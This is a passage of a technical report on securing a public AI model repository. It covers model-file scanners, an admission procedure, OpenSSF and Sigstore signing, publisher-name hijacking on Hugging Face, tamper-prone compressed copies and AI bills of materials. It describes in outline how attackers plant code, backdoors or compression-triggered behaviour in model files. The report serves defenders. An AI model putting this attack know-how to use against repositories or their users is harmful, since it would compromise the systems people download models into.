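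Qin and colleagues' own scanner uses a language model to judge how a file uses each suspicious function. On a benchmark they assembled, it detected all 92 malicious files and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. This is a promising way to cut false alarms, but an operator that adopts it would also need to secure the scanner's language model.

A scanner can also fail to reach any verdict. Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond F1*, tested three scanners on 135 groups of artificial files, 70 malicious and 65 harmless. ModelScan reached a verdict on only 67 groups, though all of those verdicts were correct. It failed to finish on 48 of the malicious groups, all of which ModelAudit and Fickling caught.

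This is a good argument for using a second scanner, but combining scanners does not reduce false alarms if one alarm is enough to flag a file. ModelAudit by itself caught all 70 malicious groups but also flagged 60 of the 65 harmless ones, and adding the other two scanners changed neither number.

An unfinished scan is especially dangerous if the hosting site reports it as a pass. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) documents malicious test files that Hugging Face labelled "Safe" although none of its scanners supported their format.

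By contrast, running the model raises few false alarms but can miss harmful code. ModelShield flagged none of the 252 harmless files, and *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) reports that all 23 Hugging Face models flagged by a similar tool were malicious. But ModelShield missed 37 of 84 files in a set labelled malicious. Of the missed files, 23 ran without doing anything harmful; some just printed a message, for instance. Others needed software that the test machine lacked, or targeted Windows when the machine ran Linux. Code that waits for a particular date or input can also stay inactive throughout the test. Ali and Case conclude that robust detection needs both methods.

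### Official and industry guidance

Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, published the main government guidance on these risks, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025), in October 2025. It revised the guidance in March 2026 with seven partner agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US (Australian Signals Directorate, list of changes, 2026).

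NCSC-NZ's edition of the revised *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* recommends weight-only formats and safe-loading settings "where possible", because these rarely have significant downsides. It suggests using model scanners but warns that their effectiveness "can be hard to verify". It also says organisations should keep a registry of tested and approved model versions, and test each new version before using it.

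Another addition is a quarantine rule: organisations keep outside material on isolated systems until they have tested it. The agencies wrote it for training data, but it suits models at least as well, because a pickle file can run harmful code as soon as somebody opens it.

The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project under the standards body OASIS, is stricter about formats. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) pairs threats with controls. These are the ones most relevant to a repository:

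- **Unsafe file formats:** use safe formats exclusively, and check a signature before loading.
- **Missing or false provenance:** keep tamper-proof records, and refuse to deploy models that lack them.
- **Vulnerable libraries:** fix each dependency to an exact version, verify its hash and scan it.
- **Outside scripts and notebooks:** review the code and run it in a secure environment.

The coalition also lists controls for privacy attacks and for models that become less accurate as the world changes, but these mostly apply to whoever trains or runs the model.

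Both documents are voluntary. For a repository, the coalition's "exclusively" is a better default than "where possible" because suppliers can usually convert their files, and "where possible" lets each supplier decide what is possible.

### An admission procedure

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that allows, quarantines or blocks each model and records the reasons, but it reports no test results. The procedure below adapts this design to a public repository, where every submission starts in quarantine. The procedure assumes that the operator has a security lead who does not answer to the team recruiting new models, since that team has a reason to want alarms dismissed.

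1. **Quarantine.** The operator puts the submission in isolated storage and computes a hash of every file. A reviewer compares the files with the supplier's list and checks that their sizes make sense. (The remote-control malware that Ali and Case found claimed to be a model of about 300 MB, but its weight file was only 10 KB.) Missing, unlisted or implausibly sized files are a failure, and the submission goes back to the supplier. Nobody may release a model early. Ali and Case caught another malicious model within an hour of its upload, and it already had 126 downloads.

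2. **Format allow-list.** The repository accepts weights in safetensors, and in GGUF if a reviewer extracts and reads the template. A pickle file or a custom script is a failure. The security lead may make a written exception for a script if no standard library can load the model, but only after a person has read the code. If AIKosh's models resembled those on Hugging Face, about two a year would include custom code, so reading all of it is realistic.

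3. **Conversion.** The supplier converts any pickle files and submits both versions. If the supplier can't, the operator does it on a disposable machine with no network access. Conversion means loading the old file, which can set off whatever is inside, and the Coalition for Secure AI warns that this puts conversion systems at risk. Software then compares every number in the two versions. Any difference is a failure, unless the supplier explains a deliberate change, such as rounding to save space, and the security lead accepts it.

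4. **Scanning.** At least two scanners with different methods check the original files, the converted files and any scripts. The originals matter even though users will never receive them, because malicious code in one would cast doubt on everything else from that supplier. An alarm is a failure, and so is a scan that does not finish. An analyst may clear either one with a written explanation if a second analyst agrees. The security lead settles disagreements.

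5. **Isolated loading.** The operator loads and runs the model on a machine with no network access and no real data, after installing the exact library versions that the supplier lists. Monitoring software records what the model tries to do. An attempt to contact a server, start another program or read stored passwords is a failure, as is a crash. The security lead may order another run after a crash, but may not excuse a connection attempt that nobody can explain.

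6. **Release.** The operator publishes exactly the files that passed, and records their hashes and the scanner versions in a registry of approved models. If a hash has changed since testing, the model returns to quarantine. The head of the repository must approve any model that needed an exception, and the download page must describe that exception. A new version goes through all six steps again.

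### The university's files

Suppose the university's fine-tuning software saved the four weight files in PyTorch's pickle-based format. The submission also includes a loading script the university copied from the foreign developer and a chat template the university edited.

In quarantine, the reviewer finds four files of about 4 GB each, as expected. The submission then fails the format check twice, once for the pickle files and once for the script. The university deletes the script, which is unnecessary because the standard library has supported this kind of model for months. It also converts the weights to safetensors, and the operator's software confirms that all 8 billion numbers match the originals.

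One scanner flags a function in the original files. An analyst sees that the file uses it only to rebuild arrays, and a second analyst agrees. The edited template differs from the developer's by two lines, which tell the model to answer as a teaching assistant. A reviewer reads them and accepts the change.

To load this model in isolation, the operator needs a machine with more memory than the 16 GB Ali and Case had, because the model's weights alone would fill that. The model loads and answers a few questions without trying to connect to the network.

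The files are now safe to open, although any backdoor in the base model would have survived the conversion. The model isn't ready for release yet, because the conversion changed the hash of every weight file. If the university signed the original files, its signature doesn't cover the converted ones that users will download, so the university has to sign those as well.

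## Proving that a model is the one its supplier released

The university's converted files need a signature that users can check. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a method designed for this. It comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group that works on open-source software security. The free OMS signing tool reached version 1.0 in April 2025.

### How the signature works

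*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, by Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, describes one signature that covers all of a model's files. The university's release, for example, might have nine files: four weight files, the configuration file, the tokenizer, the chat template, the licence and the model card.

1. **Hash.** The university's computer calculates a SHA-256 hash of each file.
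2. **List.** The software writes a manifest, which pairs the path of each file with its hash. The university's manifest has nine entries.
3. **Sign.** The university signs the manifest. This takes almost no time, because the signature covers nine short entries instead of 16 GB of weights.
4. **Store.** The software saves the manifest and signature in one small file beside the model. The model's own files stay as they are, so the method works with any format.
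5. **Check.** After downloading the model, the user's software checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the files again and compares the results with the list. The model passes only if every hash matches.

A supplier could instead sign each file separately, but then an attacker could combine files from different releases, such as this year's weights and last year's tokenizer, and every signature would still be valid. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) gives this as a reason for signing the list. If the supplier treats the whole model as one block, a user who needs only some of the files must still download and check all of them. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) adds that a computer can hash separate files in parallel.

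### When a file changes, disappears or appears

If an intruder changes one byte in a weight file, the file's hash no longer matches the one in the manifest, so the check fails and the operator knows which file to examine. If the intruder also writes the new hash into the manifest, the manifest's signature becomes invalid.

A model also fails the check if one of its files is missing. Red Hat demonstrated this by signing one of IBM's Granite models, deleting its configuration file and checking it again. A missing file is often the result of an interrupted download, but the operator should still reject the model, because the check can't distinguish an accident from an attack.

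If someone adds a file, all nine files listed in the manifest still match. The signing tool normally flags the extra file, but Sigstore's *Releases*, the tool's release notes, describe an option to ignore unlisted files. IBM tells Granite users to skip two paths that belong to the version-control system Git. That is reasonable on a developer's own machine, but a repository should make no such exceptions, because the extra file could be a malicious script.

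The supplier can also weaken the check by leaving files out of the manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that open model hubs rarely sign a whole release, which leaves templates and configuration files open to tampering.

### Establishing who signed

An attacker who replaces all nine files can also write a new manifest and sign it with a different key. Every hash would match and the signature would be mathematically valid. The check is therefore useful only if the user knows whose signature to expect. OMS supports several ways to establish this.

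**A long-lived key** is the simplest option. The university creates a pair of keys, guards the secret one (perhaps in a hardware device, which *model-signing 1.1.1* supports) and gives the operator the public one. This takes little work to set up, but the operator has to confirm and keep track of every supplier's key.

**A certificate from an authority** ties a public key to a name that the authority has checked. The operator can then trust a few authorities instead of confirming hundreds of keys, but suppliers must obtain and renew their certificates. Suppliers can issue their own certificates instead, but nobody else has checked the names on them, and Red Hat notes that many organisations' security policies discourage their use.

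Sigstore, an open-source signing service, lets a supplier sign a model without keeping a key. As Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains, the signer logs in with an existing account and receives a certificate that lasts only long enough to sign one model. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a transparency log, a public record whose entries can be added but not altered. The supplier stores the certificate and proof of the log entry with the model, so users can check the signature after the certificate expires. Users must specify both the account and the login service they expect, because a less careful service might accept the same address without checking who owns it.

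| | Long-lived key | Authority's certificate | Sigstore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's work | Guard the key for years | Guard the key and renew the certificate | Guard the login account |
| Operator's work | Confirm and store every supplier's key | Choose authorities and check for cancelled certificates | List accepted accounts and login services |
| Response to a theft | Remove the key everywhere | Cancel the certificate | Recover the account and search the log |
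| Signing offline | Possible | Possible | Impossible |
| Checking offline | Possible | Possible, but may miss a cancellation | Possible with the stored proof |

Google recommends Sigstore as the default because most developers don't want to manage keys. Experience with ordinary software supports this recommendation. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) checked signatures from 2023 on Maven Central, the main registry for Java software, and found that only 72.9% were valid. Problems with public keys, such as expired or missing ones, caused more than 99% of the failures. Some of the expired keys were still valid when developers signed with them, but others had already expired.

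A thief who steals a long-lived key can sign models in the university's name until the operator stops accepting that key. The signatures alone don't show which were made before the theft, so the operator should keep a dated record of every manifest it accepts. Sigstore's temporary keys are of little use to a thief, who would target the login account instead.

The log makes misuse of a stolen account visible but can't prevent it. PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* advises signers to watch the log for their own identity. A university research group probably won't do this for long, so the operator could run one monitor for all its suppliers.

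A hospital network without an internet connection can check a Sigstore signature because the proof comes with the model, but someone must periodically bring in updates to Sigstore's own public keys. An operator that doesn't want to depend on the public service can run a private one, and Sigstore has redesigned its log to make this cheaper. A private service is still hard to justify for a repository that adds ten models a month, unless its suppliers can't disclose their releases in a public log.

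### Publisher names that change hands

Many programs download a model by publisher name and model title without checking who controls the publisher name. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed how attackers can exploit this on Hugging Face. When an organisation deletes its account, somebody else can register its name and upload a malicious model under the old title. Programs that still request the old model will then receive the malicious one.

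A substituted model is especially hard to notice after one organisation takes over another's models. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new owner, so users have no reason to update their programs. If the old organisation then deletes its account and an attacker registers the name, the redirect stops working and users get the attacker's model without interruption.

Unit 42 tried the attack on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that offered models from publishers who had left Hugging Face. It registered abandoned names, uploaded models containing remote-access code and got into the machines that ran them. It also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models in this vulnerable way. Unit 42 reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans for such models daily and blocks their deployment.

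A signature check stops this attack if the user's software requires the signature to match the original publisher's identity. If the software accepts any valid signature, the attacker can sign the malicious model. Sigstore accounts that rely on email addresses can have a similar weakness. If a publisher lets its internet domain lapse, the domain's next owner may be able to log in as the publisher.

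A national repository can avoid much of the problem by never reassigning a former supplier's name. It should also store its own copies of models instead of linking to another hub. Unit 42 recommends that users request a fixed version of a model, since a request for the latest version can return a replacement without warning.

### Harmful models with valid signatures

A signature can't expose a backdoor, whether the supplier planted it or inherited it with the base model. In its case for signing, Google assumes that nobody has compromised the training systems. If an intruder alters the university's weights during fine-tuning, the university will sign the altered weights.

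CoSAI recommends signing a model as early as possible, ideally when training ends, and says it is worthwhile to sign again at publication. If the university signs its fine-tuned files as they leave the training cluster, any later edit on the office server will invalidate the signature. The university should therefore check the signature before converting the files, then sign the converted files for release.

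A signature has some use even when the model is harmful. It ties the files to an identity, so the operator can find and examine everything else the same supplier signed.

### How many models have signatures

A few large publishers now sign their models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. The Canadian company Cohere signs all its Command models on Hugging Face, according to its *Securing AI supply chains* (2025). IBM offers signatures for Granite models but still calls the feature experimental.

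A "Signed" label may refer to the distributor's signature rather than the developer's. NVIDIA's catalogue displays the label on a page for Llama 3.1, which Meta developed, but users check the signature against NVIDIA's certificate. The signature therefore shows that they have the files NVIDIA published, and they must trust NVIDIA to have copied Meta's model faithfully. OpenSSF and Google's Kaggle have built a prototype that signs models automatically at upload, which saves suppliers work but can't detect changes made before then.

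Fewer systems check signatures automatically. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that verification during download remains manual, even when publishers sign their models. Sigstore does offer an add-on that checks a model before the program using it starts. The add-on works with Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on groups of machines. None of the four public services described earlier has published rules that require a model to be signed before admission.

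The current share of signed models is unknown. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* counted about 1,240 signed changes among 2.02 million on Hugging Face in 2023, or 0.06%, and only 296 of those signatures were valid. The count covered models with at least five recorded changes. It predates OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) and measured signatures on individual Git changes, so it doesn't show what share of models have OMS signatures today. Signing is more common in ordinary software. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.59% of 5.87 billion recorded code changes.

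Suppliers are unlikely to close this gap voluntarily. In 2023, 97.1% of files on Maven Central, which requires signatures, were signed, compared with 1% or less on each of the three registries without a requirement. The same research found that the 2020 SolarWinds attack, one of the largest software supply-chain attacks, had no discernible effect on signing rates. But the rate fell on PyPI, the main registry for Python software, after it removed parts of its website that encouraged signing.

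An operator that requires signatures should also provide a tool that makes them correctly. Docker Hub, a registry of packaged applications, had no invalid signatures in the sample because its signing tool does not upload invalid ones.

### Compressed and converted copies

Many people will want a smaller version of the university's model. Storing each weight in about 4 bits instead of 16 shrinks it from 16 GB to roughly 4 or 5 GB, with some loss of precision. Like the earlier conversion to safetensors, this changes the hash of every weight file, so the smaller copy needs its own signature.

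Someone other than the original supplier usually makes these copies. The converter can sign the result, but *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that a dishonest converter can also put a valid signature on a tampered copy. To prove that a copy came from the signed original, someone has to repeat the conversion and get the same hashes.

Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories with GGUF files. None recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion reliably. Nineteen model cards named the release of the conversion software, but none fully described how that software was built. Those details matter because different builds can round intermediate results differently, which changes some of the stored weights.

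They then tried to recreate eight compressed files from four of the repositories. The model cards gave enough information to recreate only one. After they added the precision used for each part of the model and the right build setting, seven of the eight recreated files matched the originals exactly on ordinary PC processors, and five did on Arm processors. Most of the problem is therefore poor record-keeping, which a standard can fix. In a separate test, one build setting produced identical files on both kinds of processor, with no measurable loss of quality.

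Some conversions also use a calibration file, which records estimates of how much each weight matters. Liu and Tsai tried to regenerate one from the same text and model, but none of its 186 entries exactly matched the original. Using their version changed 141 of the compressed model's 335 blocks of weights. Whoever converts the model therefore has to publish the calibration file itself.

Only an exact match with the expected result rules out tampering through small edits to a model's weights. Liu and Tsai made a small model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot" by editing the weights for a single word, and every edit was too small for their statistical checks to catch.

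The simplest solution is for the repository to compress the signed original itself, sign the copy in its own name and publish the settings so that others can repeat the compression. Even if others reproduce the copy exactly, it may not be safe, because an attacker can design a model that turns harmful only after compression. The operator therefore also needs to test how the compressed copy behaves.

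### A minimum clause

A standard could put these requirements in terms that an inspector can check:

1. **Signature.** After the last change to any file, the supplier signs one manifest that lists every file in the release with its SHA-256 hash.
2. **Identity.** At registration, the supplier names the key, certificate or account it will use, and the operator confirms this through a separate channel. The supplier reports a theft within one day of discovering it, and the operator immediately stops accepting new signatures from that identity.
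3. **Operator's checks.** The operator verifies the signer and every hash at upload, just before publication and once a month in storage. It blocks the model if a file has changed, is missing or is not in the manifest, or if the signer is not the expected one.
4. **User's checks.** The operator provides the signature file and the expected identity with each download, and its download tool verifies them automatically. Whoever runs the model checks again just before loading it. For a gateway, that is the operator.
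5. **Copies.** A converted or compressed copy has its own signed manifest, together with a signed record of the original manifest's hash, the conversion software, its settings and any calibration file. The operator repeats the conversion and compares the hashes. For a change of format alone, it may compare the numbers instead. If the results differ, the copy enters the admission process as a new model, with the converter as its supplier.

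The monthly check is practical. Hashing a model the size of the university's takes about a minute, so a catalogue of 329 such models would take about five and a half hours of computer time.

An inspector can test the operator by submitting five versions of a small model: one intact, one with a single byte changed, one with a file missing, one with a file added, and one with a valid signature from the wrong account. The operator passes if it accepts only the intact version.

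Sigstore is probably the easiest choice for the university. The university registers a shared release account, so that its signing identity stays the same when staff change, and signs the manifest of nine files. The operator confirms that the signature came from the registered account and that all nine hashes match, then publishes the files. If a student later submits a 4-bit version without its calibration file, the operator can't repeat the conversion, so that version has to go through admission as a new model.

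## Writing and judging a bill of materials for a model

A valid signature shows who released the university's nine files, but users need a software bill of materials (SBOM) for AI to see what went into them. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, made up of the G7 countries' cyber security agencies, worked with the European Commission to publish a list of what an SBOM for AI should contain.

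### The G7 elements

The list has 50 elements, grouped into seven clusters.

| Cluster | Elements | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The bill itself: its author, date, version and signature |
| System level properties | 9 | The whole AI system, including its components and data flows |
| Models | 13 | Each model's name, producer, hash, training and licence |
| Datasets properties | 10 | Each dataset's content, provenance, sensitivity and hash |
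| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware the system needs |
| Security properties | 4 | Security controls, certifications and known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security test results and measures such as uptime |

The G7 wrote the list for complete AI systems, such as a chatbot that combines two models with a database. A repository that only hands out model files can ignore a good deal of it, since stored files have no uptime. These elements matter most for distribution:

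- **Model hash.** The bill gives a hash of the weights, the model file "or other model related artifacts". The university could therefore hash one weight file, all four or something else. The best choice is the hash of its signed manifest, because that single value covers all nine files.
- **Lineage.** This is the record of which models a model came from. It has no element of its own. The G7 puts it in the model description, along with capabilities and limitations, where software can't easily search for it. However, a metadata element lets the author state that one component is "largely derived from" another, and a repository should insist on having the base model there.
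- **Training properties.** These are the techniques used at each stage of training. A link to documentation is enough, though the operator should keep a copy because web pages change.
- **Dataset provenance.** This covers who collected the data, from where and how, and what they did to clean and label it. A separate element holds the dataset's hash, so that people can later tell whether a model used a version that turned out to be poisoned.
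- **Vulnerability references.** The bill links to a database of known flaws. A link works better than a printed list, which would be out of date as soon as somebody found another flaw.

If the bill's author can't find a version number or access a file to hash it, the G7 wants the entry marked as unknown. The group also considered an element for how autonomously a system acts, but left it out because countries may handle that question differently. In its announcement, *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French agency ANSSI expects the document to change as AI develops.

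The elements are voluntary. The working group states that an SBOM for AI "by itself is not sufficient" and that organisations have to connect it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories. The list improves security only if someone checks its components against newly reported vulnerabilities.

Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, question whether an optional list can be called a minimum. Friedman previously led the US government's work on SBOMs for ordinary software, which did set a baseline. Friedman and Leiserson also object that some elements, such as "security controls", are so open-ended that two organisations would fill them in differently, and that the G7 did not develop the list in an open process with industry. They offer 21 fields as a starting point for discussion, 12 for datasets and 9 for models, with separate fields for lineage.

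A repository operator that learns of a backdoor in a base model needs to find every derivative within minutes. It can't do that if each supplier has described the base model in its own free-form paragraph.

### The university's entry

A shortened bill for the invented submission might look like this. The last column shows where the university gets each answer.

| Field | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
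| Model | Teaching assistant, 8 billion parameters, version 1.0 | University knows |
| Release hash | SHA-256 hash of the signed manifest | University knows |
| Base model | Name, release and hashes of the files the university downloaded | University knows |
| Official hashes of the base model | Values published with that release | Developer |
| Fine-tuning | Method, settings, dates and software versions | University knows |
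| Fine-tuning data | 60,000 questions and answers from its own courses, names removed, hash recorded | University knows |
| Base model's training method | General training on text, then training to follow instructions | Developer |
| Base model's training data | Public web pages and licensed text | Developer |
| Exact sources, filtering and hashes of that data | Unknown | Nobody outside the developer knows |
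| Software and machines that trained the base model | Unknown | Nobody outside the developer knows |
| Licence | The university's terms, subject to the developer's | University and developer |
| Known flaws | Links to both organisations' security pages | University and developer |

Two of the 12 rows are unknown, but they cover most of what shaped the model. Developers typically train a model of this size on trillions of pieces of text, while the university added 60,000 questions and answers. An operator that judged bills by the percentage of fields filled in would rate this one highly and learn little from it.

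A supplier may also write "unknown" for information it has but won't disclose. Friedman and Leiserson distinguish this from information the supplier doesn't have, and they want bills to record both kinds of gap explicitly. A standard should require a different word for each. The university can honestly write "unknown" about the sources of the base model's data. If the foreign developer submitted the base model, it would have to write "withheld", and the operator could then ask to see the information in confidence.

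Adding the bill to the signed manifest as a tenth file would be a mistake, because the university will want to correct the bill from time to time, and every correction would invalidate the signature on a model that hadn't changed. The G7's metadata elements solve this by giving the bill its own version, date and signature. The hash of the manifest shows which release the bill describes.

### SPDX and CycloneDX

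The two dominant formats for ordinary SBOMs, SPDX from the Linux Foundation and CycloneDX from OWASP (a software security non-profit), now also cover AI. Organisations tend to choose SPDX for tracking licences and provenance, and CycloneDX for managing vulnerabilities, according to *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025).

SPDX 3.0, released in April 2024, added a set of 20 fields for AI models, five of them required, and a set of 18 for datasets, six of them required. The working group started from 103 candidate fields and kept the required ones few, choosing those that real projects were most likely to have.

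CycloneDX treats a model as a type of software component and nests a model card inside it. *Minimum Elements: Data Field Requirements for AI SBOM*, a proposal for the open-source checking tool sbomqs, suggests how to express an earlier German list of AI elements in this format. The two formats would record parts of the university's entry as follows.

| Information | SPDX 3.0 | CycloneDX |
|---|---|---|
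| The model | An entry in the AI profile | A component of type `machine-learning-model` |
| Fine-tuning method | `informationAboutTraining` and `hyperparameter` | `modelCard.modelParameters` |
| Fine-tuning data | An entry in the Dataset profile, with `dataCollectionProcess` | A component of type `data` |
| Limitations | `limitation` | Inside `modelCard` |

Both formats can also record that one component descends from another, which is where the base model belongs.

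Rajbahadur and colleagues, some of whom helped write the SPDX fields, found that SPDX could hold 13 of the 14 items that the EU's AI Act requires for registering high-risk systems. The exception was the parties involved in testing. The researchers concede that SPDX did well on medical-device rules partly because of its free-text fields, which can hold almost anything but are hard for software to process.

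*AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025), however, compared both formats with its own list of security information about models and found that CycloneDX 1.6 covered little beyond basic identity. Neither format had dedicated fields for whether files are safe to load, the integrity of the tokenizer, or the results of tests on the running model. A repository produces some of this evidence during its admission checks and can publish the results as a signed attestation alongside the bill.

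For an operator, the choice of format matters less than the choice of fields, because it can accept both formats and load them into one database as long as both contain the same mandatory information. Small suppliers will probably need help with either format. *AIBoMGen* (2026) reports that competing formats confuse developers and that having to update a bill by hand discourages many of them. A web form that writes the file would spare a university group from learning the format.

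Software can fill in part of the form. Rajbahadur and colleagues describe a trial at a large multinational software company in which public web pages and programming interfaces supplied 40% of the fields for models made by other organisations. A person had to find the information for the other 60%, or establish that nobody had published it.

### How complete bills are on Hugging Face

The largest measurement so far suggests that much of this information isn't available in a usable form. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) started from a snapshot of 2,942,466 Hugging Face models and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. It used an OWASP tool that reads a model's public page and writes a CycloneDX bill from what it finds. The results therefore show what software can extract from public documentation, not what suppliers include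 in bills they write themselves.

The same tool scores each bill out of 100.

| Category | Points available | Average share filled in |
|---|---|---|
| Required structure | 20 | 100% |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% |
| Basic facts about the model | 20 | 82% |
| Model card | 30 | 20% |
| External references | 10 | 68% |

These averages come to about 57 points, and deductions for missing important fields lower the mean score to 54.3. Scores ranged from 46.6 to 68.7, so even the best bills were far from complete. The lowest scores also overstate how complete those bills are, because the tool itself fills in the required structure, which consists of items such as the format's name and a serial number.

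A licence appeared in 73.1% of bills of materials, training datasets in 39.4%, technical limitations in 16.7% and a safety-risk assessment in 9.8%. Nearly every bill had a description, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions, about 0.2%, contained anything beyond placeholder text.

The tool probably caused some of the gaps. No bill recorded an intended use or information about training, although model cards on Hugging Face often discuss both. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction rules may affect which fields appear. The sample is also skewed toward text-generation models, which make up 84% of it.

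Suppliers' documentation habits also matter. Among models whose pages cited a research paper and named their datasets, 49% had documented limitations, compared with 7% of models that did neither. A university that already writes papers about its models has most of the material for a good bill of materials.

The score is a poor guide for a repository, though. The study's fields include neither a hash of the weights nor the name of a base model, so a supplier could raise its score considerably without disclosing the two facts an operator needs most. Requiring a dozen meaningful answers would do more good than rewarding suppliers for completing 50 fields.

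### What the EU requires of model makers

The G7 elements may still gain some force through contracts and purchasing rules, as Morgan Lewis expects in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026). The EU's AI Act already imposes binding duties on the makers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. AI Tech Connect lists four duties: technical documentation, information for organisations that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content.

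The dates have caused some confusion, because a package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus postponed other parts of the Act this year. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* confirms that it left the duties for general-purpose models alone. The current timetable is:

- **2 August 2025.** The duties began to apply to models placed on the EU market from that day on, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains.
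- **2 August 2026.** The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce them. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.
- **24 August 2026.** The office sent its first formal requests for information to model makers, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.
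- **2 August 2027.** Makers of models that were on the market before August 2025 must comply by this date, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*.
- **December 2027 and August 2028.** The postponed rules for high-risk systems take effect, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports. They include detailed documentation of training data and its provenance.

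The AI Office can demand the technical documentation, and organisations that build on a model receive information meant for them. Someone who downloads a model from a repository may see only the public summary, which describes the training content. The summary can't replace a bill of materials because it isn't a searchable inventory with hashes.

Open-weight models also get lighter treatment. Article 53(2) of the Act exempts makers of free and open-source models from having to prepare the technical documentation and supply the information for downstream organisations, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The copyright policy and the public summary remain compulsory.

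The summary could still improve the university's bill. If the foreign developer offers its model in the EU, it must publish a summary, which the university can link to under the base model's training data. If the developer released the model before August 2025, the university may have to wait until 2027. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, adds that organisations building on a general-purpose model can now complain to the AI Office if the model's documentation is inadequate. A national repository has no comparable power over a foreign developer.

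### India's guidelines

India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, published its own list ten months before the G7. Its *Technical Guidelines on SBOM, QBOM & CBOM, AIBOM and HBOM* (2025) set out 19 elements for an AIBOM, in either SPDX or CycloneDX. They say anyone supplying AI to government, public-sector or essential-service organisations "must" include an AIBOM. But the law firm AZB & Partners' *CERT-In's New BOM Guidelines* (2025) describes the guidelines as voluntary, while treating them as a sign of what the government intends.

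The Indian list includes some elements that the G7's lacks, such as unsuitable uses of the model and the environmental impact of training, but it is weaker on identifying the model. It has an element for a digital signature on the model or the bill but no separate one for a hash. It mentions lineage only as a best practice, so a supplier could fill in all 19 elements without clearly naming the base model.

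CERT-In belongs to the same ministry that runs AIKosh. AIKosh's published rules don't require an AIBOM. AIKosh could add the base model and the hash to CERT-In's list and require uploaders to complete it.

### The case against disclosure

Many developers regard the details of their training data as trade secrets. Friedman and Leiserson expect these details to be missing most often for the most widely used models, so a repository that required full public disclosure might be unable to offer those models. American rules for internet-connected vehicles offer a compromise. According to Morgan Lewis, the Commerce Department first proposed requiring importers and manufacturers to file a bill of materials every year. After companies objected that the information was sensitive, it let them keep the records and produce them on request.

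A repository could divide the bill of materials into a public part and a confidential part for the operator, but a hospital using the model would then have to trust the operator to act on information the hospital can't see. The name of the base model should always be public, because everyone who uses a derivative inherits the base model's flaws and licence terms.

Copyright also makes suppliers cautious. A developer that names a dataset full of copied books gives publishers evidence for a lawsuit, while a less honest competitor can write "unknown" and avoid one. This objection is weaker for developers that operate in the EU, because they must publish a summary of their data anyway. A security standard also needs only a dataset's name, version and hash, not a list of every work in it. But the name of a notorious dataset may be all the evidence a publisher needs. The operator can at least reduce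 the reward for dishonesty by removing any model whose supplier falsely wrote "unknown".

Attackers could also use a detailed bill. Exact library versions show which known flaws to try, and a list of data sources shows where to plant harmful examples. CERT-In advises organisations to encrypt AIBOM data and control access to it. This advice suits a bank's internal systems better than a public model, whose configuration file already reveals its design and much of the software it needs. The university should withhold details of its training machines, its internal security controls and any data source that outsiders can edit, but publish the rest, because hiding it would mostly inconvenience defenders.

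The complaint that nobody reads this paperwork has the most evidence. For almost every model in the Hugging Face sample, suppliers either left a placeholder description or wrote none that software could find. *AIBoMGen* cites a survey in which only about half of the respondents were familiar with SBOMs. A startup engineer told Rajbahadur and colleagues that the company usually put documentation last, and that explaining everything afterwards took a lot of time.

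A bill of materials can be useful even if nobody reads it in full, because software can search it in an emergency. That works only if the relevant fields are exact and always present. Friedman and Leiserson add that a buyer can easily check whether a bill exists and is well formed, and can treat a false entry as a breach of contract.

They also warn governments not to require AIBOMs until the contents are agreed, since suppliers would otherwise have to fill in a different form for every customer. Their model legislation allows 540 days to settle the list of contents and another 180 to write it into purchasing rules, about two years in total. A repository can start sooner if it uses only fields that most existing lists share.

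### Fields a minimum should require

A field deserves to be mandatory if the supplier can answer it honestly and the operator will use the answer. Nine groups meet that test:

1. **Release.** The model's name, version and supplier, and the hash of the signed manifest.
2. **Base models.** The name, exact release, developer and developer's country for each one, and the hashes of the files the supplier used. If the supplier trained its model on another model's answers, that model counts too. A supplier that started from nothing writes "none".
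3. **Changes.** What the supplier did to the base model, when, and with which versions of which software.
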